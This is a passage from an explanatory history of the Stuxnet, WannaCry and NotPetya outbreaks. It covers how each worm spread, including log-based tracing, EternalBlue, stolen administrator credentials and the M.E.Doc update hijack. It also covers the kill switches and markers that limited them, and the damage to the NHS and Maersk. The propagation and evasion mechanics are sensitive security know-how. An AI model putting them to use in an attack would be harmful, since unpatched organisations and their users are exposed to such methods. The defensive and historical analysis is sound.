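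Even if the date were settled, the cause would be uncertain. The institute called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the losses but noted that 15 minutes might not be long enough for a centrifuge to reach 1,410 hertz. In the 50-minute attack, the speed might fall by less than 200 hertz before the worm restored it. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis by a control systems specialist, adds that outsiders do not know how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. President Ahmadinejad admitted only that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

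Despite these doubts, the chairman of a House hearing repeated in 2025 that Stuxnet had "reportedly" destroyed 1,000 centrifuges (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). That is a plausible number for the centrifuges Iran replaced, but how many of them Stuxnet broke is unknown. If the aim was to destroy the whole plant, the attack failed. But Zetter thinks the attackers wanted slow damage that looked like bad luck, to buy time for diplomacy.

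### What the copies recorded

On 20 July 2010, about a month after the first public report, Symantec began monitoring the messages that infected computers sent to the worm's two command servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers in over 155 countries, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

This count includes only computers that could reach the Internet. On 22 August, new infections in Iran stopped appearing in the data, most likely, Symantec thought, because Iran had blocked the connections. The real total was therefore higher, and Iran's share probably was too. Kaspersky writes of hundreds of thousands of infected computers. Zetter told Congress there were millions, but said nobody knows the exact number. Symantec's figure is lower, but it comes from an actual count.

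Symantec could also work out where many of the infections began, because the worm kept a log. Each time it infected a computer, it added the time, the computer's name and the name of its network to the log, then carried the whole list to the next machine. If the worm went from computer A to B and then to C, a file recovered from C would list all three in order, even if no researcher had examined A or B.

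By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different Stuxnet files, containing records of about 12,000 infections. All of these infections traced back to ten initial ones at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. The March 2010 version accounted for nearly 8,300 of the infections, or 69%. According to Symantec's table of initial infections, the attackers planted that version on a single computer.

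The sample has several weaknesses, and Symantec pointed out most of them. Very few of the files came from the June 2009 version. It may have spread less, but newer versions may also have replaced it, or owners may have removed it, before anyone collected files. The 69% share for the March version may therefore be too high. The dates depend on each computer's clock. Most chains of infection in the sample have few or no branches, probably because so many files are missing.

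Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports that antivirus companies supplied the files in Symantec's sample. The sample was therefore less likely to include computers without antivirus software or computers cut off from the Internet, like the ones at Natanz. The article traces all 100,000 infections to ten machines, but Symantec had shown this only for the 12,000 in its sample.

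### Did it escape from Natanz?

According to the 2012 *New York Times* article, the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz, but an error in the code let it spread to an engineer's computer while that computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later left the plant and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began copying itself around the world.

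David Sanger, who wrote the article, told the same story in an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012). He said he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first assumed that intelligence officials had released the worm outside the plant, hoping it would find its way in.

The logs in copies of Stuxnet support the assumption that the worm began spreading outside the Natanz plant. If it had started inside, the logs of copies found elsewhere would begin with a computer in the plant. Symantec researcher Liam O Murchu concluded that every infection had begun outside the plant, according to Grooten's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014). Langner had already rejected the idea that the worm escaped from the plant, according to *Stuxnet* (2013), Malwarebytes' summary of his paper.

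Kaspersky reached the same conclusion from more than 2,000 files it had collected itself, and used the network names in the logs to identify the five organisations. It was sure of only some of them. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, the main maker of Iran's centrifuges, but it could have been another company with "Kala" in its name.

The largest outbreak began at Behpajooh, an industrial automation company in Isfahan, on 23 March 2010. On 24 April the worm spread to a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh used an enormous number of computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. Within two or three months the worm had reached thousands of machines, and by July it had reached some in Russia and Belarus.

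The story of the engineer's computer also fits badly with how the worm worked. Symantec found that the worm could attack other computers only over a local network, so connecting an infected computer to the internet would not in itself have spread it around the world. Before spreading, the worm checked such things as the date and the free space on a USB stick, but none of the checks Symantec lists would have detected whether it was still in Natanz.

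The logs don't rule out a smaller escape. A copy could have entered Natanz from one of the five companies and left on a laptop, and its log would still begin outside the plant. But such an escape can't explain the main outbreak if Kaspersky is right that the worm went directly from Behpajooh to the steelmaker.

The officials may have been right that a change to the code was partly to blame. One of them told President Obama that the Israelis had probably modified it, and the March 2010 version did have the new shortcut exploit. Zetter also thinks the worm got out of control because the attackers added too many ways for it to spread. But the nearly identical April version also infected Behpajooh, in May, and hardly spread from there, so where the worm happened to go next seems to have mattered at least as much as the code.

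### The limits its makers built in

A copy of Stuxnet on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. This slowed the worm but could not make it die out, because nothing limited the number of sticks that one computer could infect. A computer that infected five sticks could pass the worm to fifteen others. Each computer stopped infecting sticks 21 days after it was infected, but that was long enough for the worm to spread in an office where people shared them. The worm could also spread over the network.

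Stuxnet would not install itself on a computer where it found the number 19790509 in a certain Windows setting. Symantec thought this might be a do-not-infect marker. An administrator could have made a computer immune by entering the number by hand, much as Morris had feared that administrators would fool his worm with a decoy. But only Stuxnet's makers knew about the marker until researchers had analyzed the worm, and by then antivirus programs could already detect it.

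Stuxnet's stop date was 24 June 2012. The worm checked it before installing itself on a new computer and again before infecting a USB stick. The check needed no signal from the makers, so it could also stop copies on computers that were never online. But it relied on the computer's own clock, and Symantec's description does not mention the worm removing itself from a computer when the date arrived. The date also came two years after the worm's discovery and long after Microsoft had patched the shortcut flaw, so it probably prevented few infections.

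The payload's narrow targeting limited the harm. The speed attack began only if the worm found one particular model of Siemens controller, with a particular network card, connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland, and the motors had to run at the right speeds for about two weeks. Hardly any plant other than Natanz could have met all these conditions. Zetter told Congress that the worm did no damage to the other systems it infected.

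Stuxnet's targeting was not perfect. The 2010 versions still contained an unfinished copy of the valve attack, which was meant for a different Siemens controller, the 417, and could not run because part of its code was missing. But according to Symantec's step-by-step description, whenever an engineer updated a 417 from an infected computer, the worm wrote this code to the controller and altered some of its configuration without first checking for signs of Natanz. (Elsewhere in the dossier, Symantec says the worm never purposely copied this code to a controller.) If the controller already had a data block with the same number as the worm's, the worm changed three bytes in it, which Symantec warned could disrupt the controller's work.

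Stuxnet also caused some trouble on ordinary computers. To force a restart, version 0.5 crashed each computer 20 days after infecting it. Everyone who found the worm also had to remove it.

### Why the makers could not take it back

Stuxnet had an uninstall routine, and it had two ways to receive new code.

The first way was through the command servers. An infected computer that was online sent them its name, its network's name, its version of Windows and whether it had the Siemens software. The server could send back any Windows program, and the worm would run it. McDonald and colleagues call the command channel limited because the makers could only send new code through it, not detailed orders. That code could do nearly anything, including start the uninstall routine, but Symantec never saw the servers send any.

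The worm could also get updates from other infected computers on the same local network. Two copies compared version numbers, and the older one replaced itself with the newer. If one computer in an office was online, an update could reach the others through it.

The makers could therefore have attempted something close to a recall by releasing a new version that spread through each local network, set the do-not-infect marker and then uninstalled itself. Nobody has reported that they tried, and they would have faced several obstacles.

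The makers had designed the worm to reach offline computers, but an update could reach those computers only if somebody carried it there, for example on a USB stick. According to Symantec, the uninstall routine deleted the worm's files from the Windows computer. It did not clean infected project files, unplugged USB sticks or the code in a controller, so an old stick could infect a computer again unless the marker was in place.

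The makers also lost the command servers. By the time Symantec published its analysis, the two addresses that the worm contacted had been redirected to keep the makers from controlling infected computers, for example by sending a new payload. This also took away the makers' only way to remove the worm remotely. Whoever now received the worm's messages might have been able to send an uninstall order, since the worm had no strong check on who was answering, but that would have meant running code on strangers' computers without permission. Symantec instead worked with CERT and other organisations to inform the owners.

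Version 0.5 would have been even harder to recall. It stopped contacting its four command servers on 11 January 2009 but kept spreading until 4 July, so for almost six months its makers could not reach new copies over the Internet.

It's also doubtful that the makers wanted to recall the worm. According to the *New York Times*, when Obama's advisers told him that it had spread outside the Natanz plant, he decided to continue the attacks there. A complete recall would have removed the worm from the plant as well.

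### What remained after the stop date

By June 2012 antivirus companies had thousands of copies of Stuxnet, and anybody could read how it worked. Symantec's dossier described the worm's structure and listed each setting it sent to the frequency converters. The researchers held back a few details, such as the name of a file the worm used to infect Step 7 projects and how a Windows flaw that had no patch yet worked.

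Symantec did not expect many imitators, because few attackers had the resources to build anything similar. Zetter told Congress that other experts had expected imitators and were surprised not to see them. The first comparable attacks came in 2015 and 2016, when hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. In 2017 attackers tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, as Stuxnet had done at Natanz, but a mistake in their code shut the plant down and revealed the intrusion.

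These attackers may have learned from Stuxnet, but a copy of its payload would have been little use to them, because the conditions that made it harmless in other factories also made it hard to reuse. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the hearing where Zetter testified that Stuxnet worked against one specific target, while Pipedream, a set of attack tools found in 2022, was built for use in many industries.

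The shortcut flaw was much easier to reuse. Any attacker could use it to get any program from a USB stick onto a Windows computer. Microsoft patched it on 2 August 2010. Between November 2013 and June 2014, Kaspersky's products still detected attempts to exploit it 50 million times, on 19 million computers, according to Palo Alto Networks (2015). Many of these attempts must have failed.

Other programs had used the same flaw before Stuxnet did. Symantec found that a criminal program called Zlob used it in November 2008, and Kaspersky's *Patch Tuesday March 2015* (2015) adds that Fanny, a worm that spread across Pakistan on USB sticks, also did. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, therefore gave Stuxnet too much credit when it described attacks using the flaw as derived from Stuxnet, although Stuxnet did make the flaw famous. Attackers later reused EternalBlue, another state-built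 tool, more directly, because the exploit itself leaked.

The patch for the shortcut flaw was incomplete. In early 2015 a researcher named Heerklotz examined it to see what Microsoft had changed. He told Threatpost that after about ten hours he had found a way round it through other parts of the same code. He reported this to an HP programme that passes flaws on to software makers, and Microsoft issued a second patch in March.

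CIO's *Windows PCs remained vulnerable to Stuxnet-like LNK attacks after 2010 patch* quotes HP's researchers as saying that the first patch had failed and that every Windows computer had been open to "exactly the same attack" for more than four years. This slightly overstates the problem. The first patch did block the method that Stuxnet had used, and Threatpost noted that nobody had publicly reported a problem with the patch until then. But an attacker who had spent the same ten hours on it could have infected fully updated computers.

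## The leaked EternalBlue exploit and WannaCry in 2017

EternalBlue was an exploit that let an attacker take over a Windows computer over a network, without needing a password or anyone at the computer to open a file. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, reportedly used it for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online, and four weeks later a worm called WannaCry was using it to lock hospital computers.

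The flaw was in version 1 of Server Message Block (SMBv1), a protocol that Windows computers use to share files. According to Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144*, a security company's summary of the official record, specially made packets could overflow a piece of memory on the receiving computer and make it run the attacker's code. The Morris worm exploited the same sort of mistake in finger. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failure, instead calls the flaw a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Windows versions from XP to 10 had the flaw.

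### A patch, then a leak

The Shadow Brokers began leaking what looked like NSA tools in August 2016, and on 7 January 2017 they offered dozens more for auction. On 14 March, Microsoft patched the SMBv1 flaw that EternalBlue exploited. On 14 April, the group published EternalBlue for anybody to download. Fortune (2017) reported the next day that Microsoft had already patched the flaws, and that many people believed the Shadow Brokers were a front for the Russian government. A month later, according to The Hill, the US government still had not publicly acknowledged that the NSA made the tool.

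Nobody could recall EternalBlue after the leak, because anyone could copy the files. But each installed patch reduced the number of computers it could attack. A computer patched in March was safe from every copy, including copies whose holders nobody had identified. If every owner had installed the patch in time, the exploit would have been useless when the Shadow Brokers published it.

Many owners had not installed the patch. The leak also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an intruder return to a computer and install other programs. Shodan, which runs a search engine for Internet-connected devices, reported in *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* that it at first found DoublePulsar on about 100,000 of them. That number fell slowly, then sharply once WannaCry appeared, so people outside the NSA were evidently using its tools before the worm made them widely known.

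### Who told Microsoft

Most of what outsiders know about the NSA's warning to Microsoft comes from a May 2017 *Washington Post* article that relied largely on unnamed former officials. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes the *Post* as saying that the NSA "eventually warned Microsoft after learning about EternalBlue's theft". Mike McNerney, a former Defense Department official, confirmed the warning on the record. *Software is infrastructure* dates the warning to February 2017.

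On the day of the leak, however, Microsoft told a reporter that it had not heard from any "individual or organization", according to the national security blog emptywheel (2017). Microsoft may have meant that nobody had contacted it about the files published that day, or it may have been protecting its source. The *Post*'s account is still more believable, because it explains why Microsoft fixed a flaw at least five years old just one month before the exploit became public.

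### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry appeared on Friday 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It combined a worm with ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. Each copy worked roughly like this:

1. It tried to connect to a particular web address. If it got an answer, it quit.
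2. If it got no answer, it encrypted the computer's files and displayed a demand for payment in Bitcoin.
3. It tried to reach other computers, many of them at random Internet addresses, through port 445, the channel that SMB uses.
4. When it found a computer without the patch, it broke in with EternalBlue and used DoublePulsar to deliver a new copy, which began at step 1.

WannaCry could infect a computer without anyone opening an email attachment. Rapid7 (2017), a security company that runs decoy computers to record attacks, saw scans of port 445 surge between 12 and 14 May and then begin to tail off. Most were attempts to find the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

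### The unregistered web address

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. to find reports of infected hospital systems all over the country. He got a copy of the worm from another researcher and ran it on a test machine. The worm tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, so he registered it. He described these events on his blog the next day, in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

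Over the previous year, Hutchins had registered several thousand web addresses found in malicious programs, which often use them for command servers. Whoever owns such an address can count the infected machines, warn their owners and sometimes take control. He pointed WannaCry's address at a sinkhole, a server that collects such traffic and keeps it away from criminals.

It took Hutchins hours to find out what he had done. Another researcher asked for the same copy of the worm and could not get it to do anything. At about 6:30 p.m., an employee who had read the code told Hutchins that registering the address had triggered the encryption, and he panicked. Then he saw a post by a researcher named Darien Huss that said the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. When he changed the test machine's settings so that it could not reach the address and ran the worm once more,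 it encrypted his files. He jumped around with excitement because the test showed that registering the address had stopped the encryption.

The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says that he activated this "kill-switch" in the evening. By his own account, he registered the address in the afternoon and understood its effect in the evening. The worm had been spreading since about 9 a.m. British time, so it ran freely for roughly five and a half to nine and a half hours.

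After Hutchins registered the address, an infected machine could still break into an unpatched one and deliver a copy of WannaCry, but the new copy got an answer from the address and quit before encrypting files or infecting other machines. R, the average number of new infections per infected machine, fell to almost zero wherever copies could reach the address. All copies of that version used the same address, so one registration was enough, and Hutchins didn't need access to the infected machines or help from their owners. The registration did not remove WannaCry from any computer or close the flaw it exploited.

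Morris had worried in 1988 that somebody would fake the signal that made his worm quit, so he had one copy in seven ignore it. If WannaCry's makers had done the same, Hutchins's registration of the kill-switch domain would have cut R, the average number of machines each infected machine went on to infect, to about a seventh. That might not have stopped the worm, because each infected machine kept scanning for others until somebody cleaned or unplugged it.

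### The copies that carried on

Registration came too late for machines that had already passed the check. Their files stayed encrypted, and copies already running could go on scanning.

It also did nothing for machines that could not reach the address, because a copy treated any failed connection as a reason to carry on. Stuxnet's stop date, by contrast, needed no connection at all. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry infected more than 10,000 computers at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. According to *Ransomware* (2022), a study of attacks on Windows networks, TSMC had deliberately kept computers on its internal network off the Internet. This protected them from outside attackers, but once the worm was inside, it also cut them off from the one server that might have stopped it. (That variant may not have included the check anyway.)

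The check also depended on the server staying online. Hutchins's sinkholes nearly reached their maximum load on the first afternoon, partly because they were already handling traffic from another large group of infected computers. Attackers later tried to knock the address offline with a flood of traffic, according to *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021). Any copy that started during an outage would have encrypted files. The same would have happened if an Internet provider had mistaken the address for a criminal server and blocked it, and Hutchins thanked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for helping to prevent such mistakes.

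Finally, anybody could change the program. The day after the outbreak, Hutchins warned that the program's makers only had to remove the check and try again, and the last version researchers observed had no check.

### What the check was for

Some reporters interpreted the check as a deliberate kill switch. HotHardware's *Security Researcher Temporarily Stops WannaCry Global Ransomware Attack Dead In Its Tracks* says WannaCry's author included the check "just in case he ever wanted to stop it from spreading".

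Hutchins thought WannaCry's request for an unregistered web address was a botched attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malicious programs in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even one that doesn't exist. A malicious program can therefore request an unregistered address and, if it gets an answer, quit before researchers learn anything, because it is probably in a sandbox. Another malicious program, Necurs, requested five random addresses and quit if all five led to the same place. WannaCry requested a single fixed address, so once Hutchins registered it, every copy that reached it quit as if it were in a sandbox.

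His explanation fits better. A maker who wanted a private way to stop the worm would hardly have chosen one that any stranger could trigger by buying a web address, though a careless maker might have. Under either explanation, the code works the same way and was in effect a stop mechanism.

### The damage

The National Audit Office says WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. *Software is infrastructure* estimates that it affected over 300,000 computers in 150 countries and cost about $4 billion, which it calls conservative.

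The best figures are for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, though the auditors acknowledged gaps in what they knew. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infections, though some had a few infected devices. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Many trusts had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no central advice, so they could not get the advice by email when it came. Sites had cut themselves off from the fixes in a similar way during the Morris worm in 1988.

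NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations, and estimated a total of 19,494. People usually quote the estimate, though nearly two-thirds of it is inferred from the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. Neither figure includes appointments with family doctors, which nobody counted. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and officials told the auditors that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom.

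The damage to the NHS could have been worse. The attack began on a Friday, and most family doctors close at weekends. Between 15 May and mid-September, the NHS found 92 more organisations with computers trying to contact Hutchins's address. Some of these were probably running security checks, but others had caught the worm after he registered the address, so they lost no files. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England attributed this to the worm reaching those regions before the registration took effect.

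### Patches nobody installed, and one that came late

All the infected NHS organisations had computers that lacked the patch or ran an unsupported version of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts to install it on 17 March and again on 28 April, but could not compel them. All 88 trusts that it had inspected before the attack had failed its security assessment.

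About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, including machines such as MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update. Silicon UK's *How One Security Reseacher Stopped WannaCry Ransomware Attack* noted that Microsoft issued a patch for XP and another old system, Server 2003, immediately after the attack, and admitted that this was unusual. The patch helped owners who had no other patch to install. But XP machines were a minority of those infected in the NHS, so an XP patch in March would have prevented only a small part of the damage there.

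The outbreak prompted people to patch their machines. By the Sunday evening, 44% of English family doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches, but progress was slower elsewhere. Some time after WannaCry, Shodan still found 91,081 vulnerable machines directly reachable from the Internet. In July 2022, Kopriva found 5,565 in Shodan's data (*EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, 2022). If the first count dates from the middle of 2017, the number fell by 94% in five years, or by half about every fifteen months. Some of the 5,565 were decoys set up by researchers, but Kopriva thought that well over half were real.

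In May 2019, *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) repeated a news report that as many as 1.7 million devices were still vulnerable. The report's lower figure of one million came from Shodan and, according to *Ransomware*, counted computers with SMBv1 switched on. Patched computers can also have SMBv1 switched on, so the lower figure is a poor measure of how many still had the flaw.

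Scans from the Internet miss computers behind a firewall. In 2017, SecurityWeek reported on a free scanner that let administrators check their own networks. One network of about 10,000 computers had only two with the flaw, but two would have been enough to let an attacker in.

Rapid7 (2020) found that most of the Windows machines exposing SMB to the Internet still had the default network name from an automatic installation. It concluded that their owners had almost certainly exposed them by accident, so another warning might not reach anyone who knew the machine was there. In February 2022, almost five years after WannaCry and NotPetya had both used EternalBlue, the US cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use, with an August deadline for fixing it.

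### Should the NSA have told Microsoft sooner?

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw to the maker or keep it for spying and attacks. Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reports that the White House later published the rules, which had been secret. Outsiders don't know whether EternalBlue went through the process before the theft. But according to the *Post* article, as quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), NSA staff saw how much havoc the tool could cause if it got loose, and some discussed whether to tell Microsoft.

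Critics argue that a government that keeps a software flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to it. Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* points out that American infrastructure and national security systems ran the same software, and concludes that a process that leaves such a dangerous flaw unpatched for years serves national security badly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also criticised governments for stockpiling flaws. *Software is infrastructure* cites a later Symantec finding that, despite the secrecy, Chinese groups had obtained the flaw by February 2016, about a year before the NSA's warning.

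The NSA's defenders point mainly to the intelligence that EternalBlue produced. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that a former NSA official called it "unreal". An agency that discloses every flaw as soon as it finds it loses such intelligence, while its rivals keep theirs. Security experts told Reuters, in a story carried by Fortune (2017), that the NSA had behaved responsibly by warning Microsoft a month before the leak, and that the Shadow Brokers and those who failed to patch were more directly to blame.

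The experts' point supports how the NSA handled the theft, but not its failure to report the flaw during the five years before. Even on the theft, emptywheel complained that the agency had had at least 96 days before the leak to warn Microsoft about the files. If the NSA was using the flaw by 2012, an immediate report would have reached Microsoft while it still supported Windows XP, and XP users would have got an ordinary patch. Owners would also have had years to install it rather than 59 days. Some would still have done nothing, as Kopriva's count suggests, but far fewer machines would have been vulnerable to WannaCry. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether the intelligence was worth that risk, because its benefits are secret.

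AI has since made it harder to keep a flaw exclusive. In an article abstract carried by Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway writes that AI models can now find exploitable flaws on their own, at unprecedented speed and scale. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming flood of such discoveries requires the US to change how it decides which flaws to keep secret. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, adds that governments may have fewer flaws to choose from. If a rival with a good model can find the same flaw within months, keeping it secret yields less intelligence for the same risk. Reporting more flaws also means more patches for owners who were already slow to install them, so Hathaway calls for large-scale coordination of patching and investment in automated repair.

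## NotPetya and its damage outside Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, six and a half weeks after WannaCry, a program called NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine. It used the same leaked exploit, but it also stole passwords, so it could infect patched computers. It soon reached more than 60 other countries and crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company TNT Express.

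NotPetya was a wiper, a program that destroys data or makes it unrecoverable, although it looked like a new version of Petya, a ransomware program from 2016, and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin.

### The M.E.Doc update

Companies in Ukraine use a program called M.E.Doc to file their taxes. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), puts its users at about a million businesses, or 80% of those in the country.

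After the attack, M.E.Doc's maker let Cisco investigators examine its servers. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that the attackers had hidden a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Every two minutes, the backdoor contacted the update server's address to check for commands. Each request included the official registration number of the company using that copy, so the attackers could identify the company.

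On the morning of 27 June the attackers logged in to the update server with a stolen administrator's password. They changed its settings so that it forwarded requests from M.E.Doc to their own server, which apparently sent back NotPetya. The update server's error log shows this traffic from 9:11 to 12:31 UTC. Two minutes later the attackers restored the original settings, and somebody wiped the attackers' server that evening. Talos saw no new organisation infected outside that period. Nobody at the victims' offices had to open an attachment or click on anything.

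### How it got into patched computers

Once on a computer, NotPetya tried to spread to others on the same network. Microsoft (2017) found that it used two of the Shadow Brokers' leaked exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. Microsoft had patched the flaws they used 105 days before the outbreak. But NotPetya also searched each computer for login details and used them to log in to other machines. It then started a copy of itself there with PsExec or WMI, two tools that administrators use to run programs remotely.

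Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and has patched all but one. NotPetya can use EternalBlue to take over that one. If an administrator has logged on to it recently, the login details may still be in its memory, and they may work on the other 999. NotPetya can then use those details to log on to the other machines. The patch doesn't prevent this because logging on doesn't rely on the flaw it fixes.

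Patching a flaw on most of the vulnerable machines can make an outbreak die out, but only if the worm can spread only through that flaw. A worm that also has an administrator's password can infect nearly every Windows machine on the network, including patched ones.

At Maersk, NotPetya may not have needed even one unpatched machine. Adam Banks, the company's technology chief, told a conference in 2019 that Maersk had installed the patch against EternalBlue, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. The program arrived through M.E.Doc on a server that Maersk was about to move to the cloud. An administrator with access to the whole network had logged on to that server the day before to make an inventory, and those were the first login details NotPetya stole. (Steinberg and colleagues paint a less flattering picture of Maersk's upkeep.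 Its own IT executives had complained about patching, and some of its servers had run Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported.)

NotPetya hit 55,000 machines at Maersk, not counting servers. Banks guessed that it would have hit 400 to 500 if Maersk had given administrators their privileges only for limited periods.

### How office links carried it abroad

Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya used EternalBlue only against addresses on the local network, according to the Slovak security company ESET (2017). Its other methods also worked inside company networks, but a multinational company's network can span many countries. ESET found that the affected companies outside Ukraine had VPN connections (encrypted links between separate networks over the Internet) to branches or business partners in Ukraine.

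NotPetya entered Merck's network through a server in Ukraine that automatically checked for new versions of M.E.Doc. According to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by a New Jersey appeals court, it infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network in 90 seconds, about 20,000 in five minutes, and over 40,000 in total.

When NotPetya ran on a server that assigns network addresses, it also requested a list of every section of the network and the computers in each. It could then attack computers far beyond the office where it started.

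### No remote stop and no working ransom

Nobody could stop NotPetya remotely once it was running. The backdoor accepted commands only on computers that had M.E.Doc, and neither ESET nor Microsoft describes any way to send commands to the copies that spread from those computers. The attackers stopped distributing new copies when they restored the update server's settings, but this did not affect the copies already running inside companies.

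For most victims the damage was also permanent. While NotPetya was spreading, it encrypted documents and other files. It then encrypted the key to those files with the attackers' public key and saved the result in a text file, so the attackers could in principle have recovered the key. If NotPetya had enough control over the computer, it then forced a restart, displayed a fake disk-checking message and encrypted the master file table, the index that Windows needs to find anything on the disk.

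Victims could not reverse the second stage. ESET found that the attackers could not have supplied the key to the disk, and that the ransom screen would have rejected the key anyway because it contained characters the screen did not allow. In a follow-up analysis, Microsoft reported that the ID on the ransom screen was a random string unrelated to the encryption. The attackers therefore could not have used the ID to decrypt the disk of a victim who paid and sent it in.

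The email provider Posteo closed the attackers' mailbox on the day of the attack, Wordfence (2017) reported. Victims could then no longer email the attackers to ask for a decryption key. According to Minárik's entry *NotPetya (2017)* in an online guide to international cyber law, the attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July.

An earlier attack through M.E.Doc, the same route NotPetya took, was reversible. In May 2017, ransomware called XData spread through it, mostly in Ukraine. The attackers then posted the master keys on a public forum, and ESET released a tool that decrypted the files. No such key existed for the disks that NotPetya encrypted.

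Some infected computers could still be repaired. On computers with Secure Boot, a feature that checks start-up code before running it, NotPetya's start-up code was blocked, though any files encrypted in the first stage stayed encrypted. If NotPetya detected Kaspersky's antivirus program running, it wrecked the first ten sectors of the disk instead of installing its own start-up code, but Microsoft said such computers had a good chance of starting again after two repair commands.

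Banks later recalled that Microsoft had managed to break the encryption on Maersk's PCs, one device at a time. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that recovery was impossible once the ransom screen had appeared after the restart, though Microsoft may have been working on computers that had not reached that stage. Decrypting PCs individually was no use to a company with tens of thousands of them disabled.

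### A protective file that came too late

NotPetya could be blocked on individual computers. When it started, it looked for a file with its own name in the main Windows folder and quit if it found one, probably to avoid running twice on the same computer. Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, worked out that anyone could protect a computer by creating an empty file called "perfc" in that folder.

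Cybereason called this a kill switch. Serper called it only a "temporary workaround" and contrasted it with the web address that had stopped WannaCry, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston security researcher discovers 'vaccine' for Petya ransomware*. The reason, Colon wrote in *Security Researcher Finds Petya "Vaccine"*, was that somebody had to create the file on each computer separately. Stuxnet's do-not-infect marker also had to be set on each computer separately.

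Wordfence passed on the discovery of a file that could protect machines from NotPetya at 3:19 p.m. Pacific time, about ten hours after the attackers had stopped delivering the malware through M.E.Doc. Merck had lost half its machines in the first five minutes. Administrators of clean networks could still use the file as a precaution, but it could not recover encrypted disks.

### Maersk

Maersk handled nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity and ran 76 port terminals. NotPetya entered through a computer in the company's Odessa office and "ran out of things to infect" within about seven minutes, by Banks's account. Maersk's IT staff had a plan and a budget to divide the network into separate parts, which would have slowed the spread. But the work did not count towards IT executives' pay, and nobody carried it out.

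Disconnecting the global network took about two hours, according to Steinberg and colleagues, or six to eight hours, according to Banks's later account. Both are far longer than seven minutes. In the Copenhagen headquarters, only 8 of 3,492 computers still worked. Seventeen terminals could not load or unload ships, and lorries queued outside them. Employees kept paper records and took bookings through WhatsApp and their private email accounts.

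Maersk found backups for most of its servers but none for its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that stored the map of the network and controlled who could log in to what. Each domain controller copied its data to the others so that they could restore it if it failed, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once.

After calling hundreds of IT staff around the world, the recovery team found one intact domain controller, in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya arrived. The office's Internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to the recovery centre in Britain.

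Banks gave a different account in a talk eight years after the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that he said the server was in Lagos, Nigeria, and the company jet collected the drive. The handover in Nigeria may explain the discrepancy. In both versions, a power cut saved the server, and Banks thought this shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

Maersk was lucky that one of its 150 servers was offline during the attack, though perhaps less lucky than it sounds. If each server is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. If each is offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance drops to 14%. Maersk could have guaranteed the same protection by keeping one recent copy of the server data unplugged.

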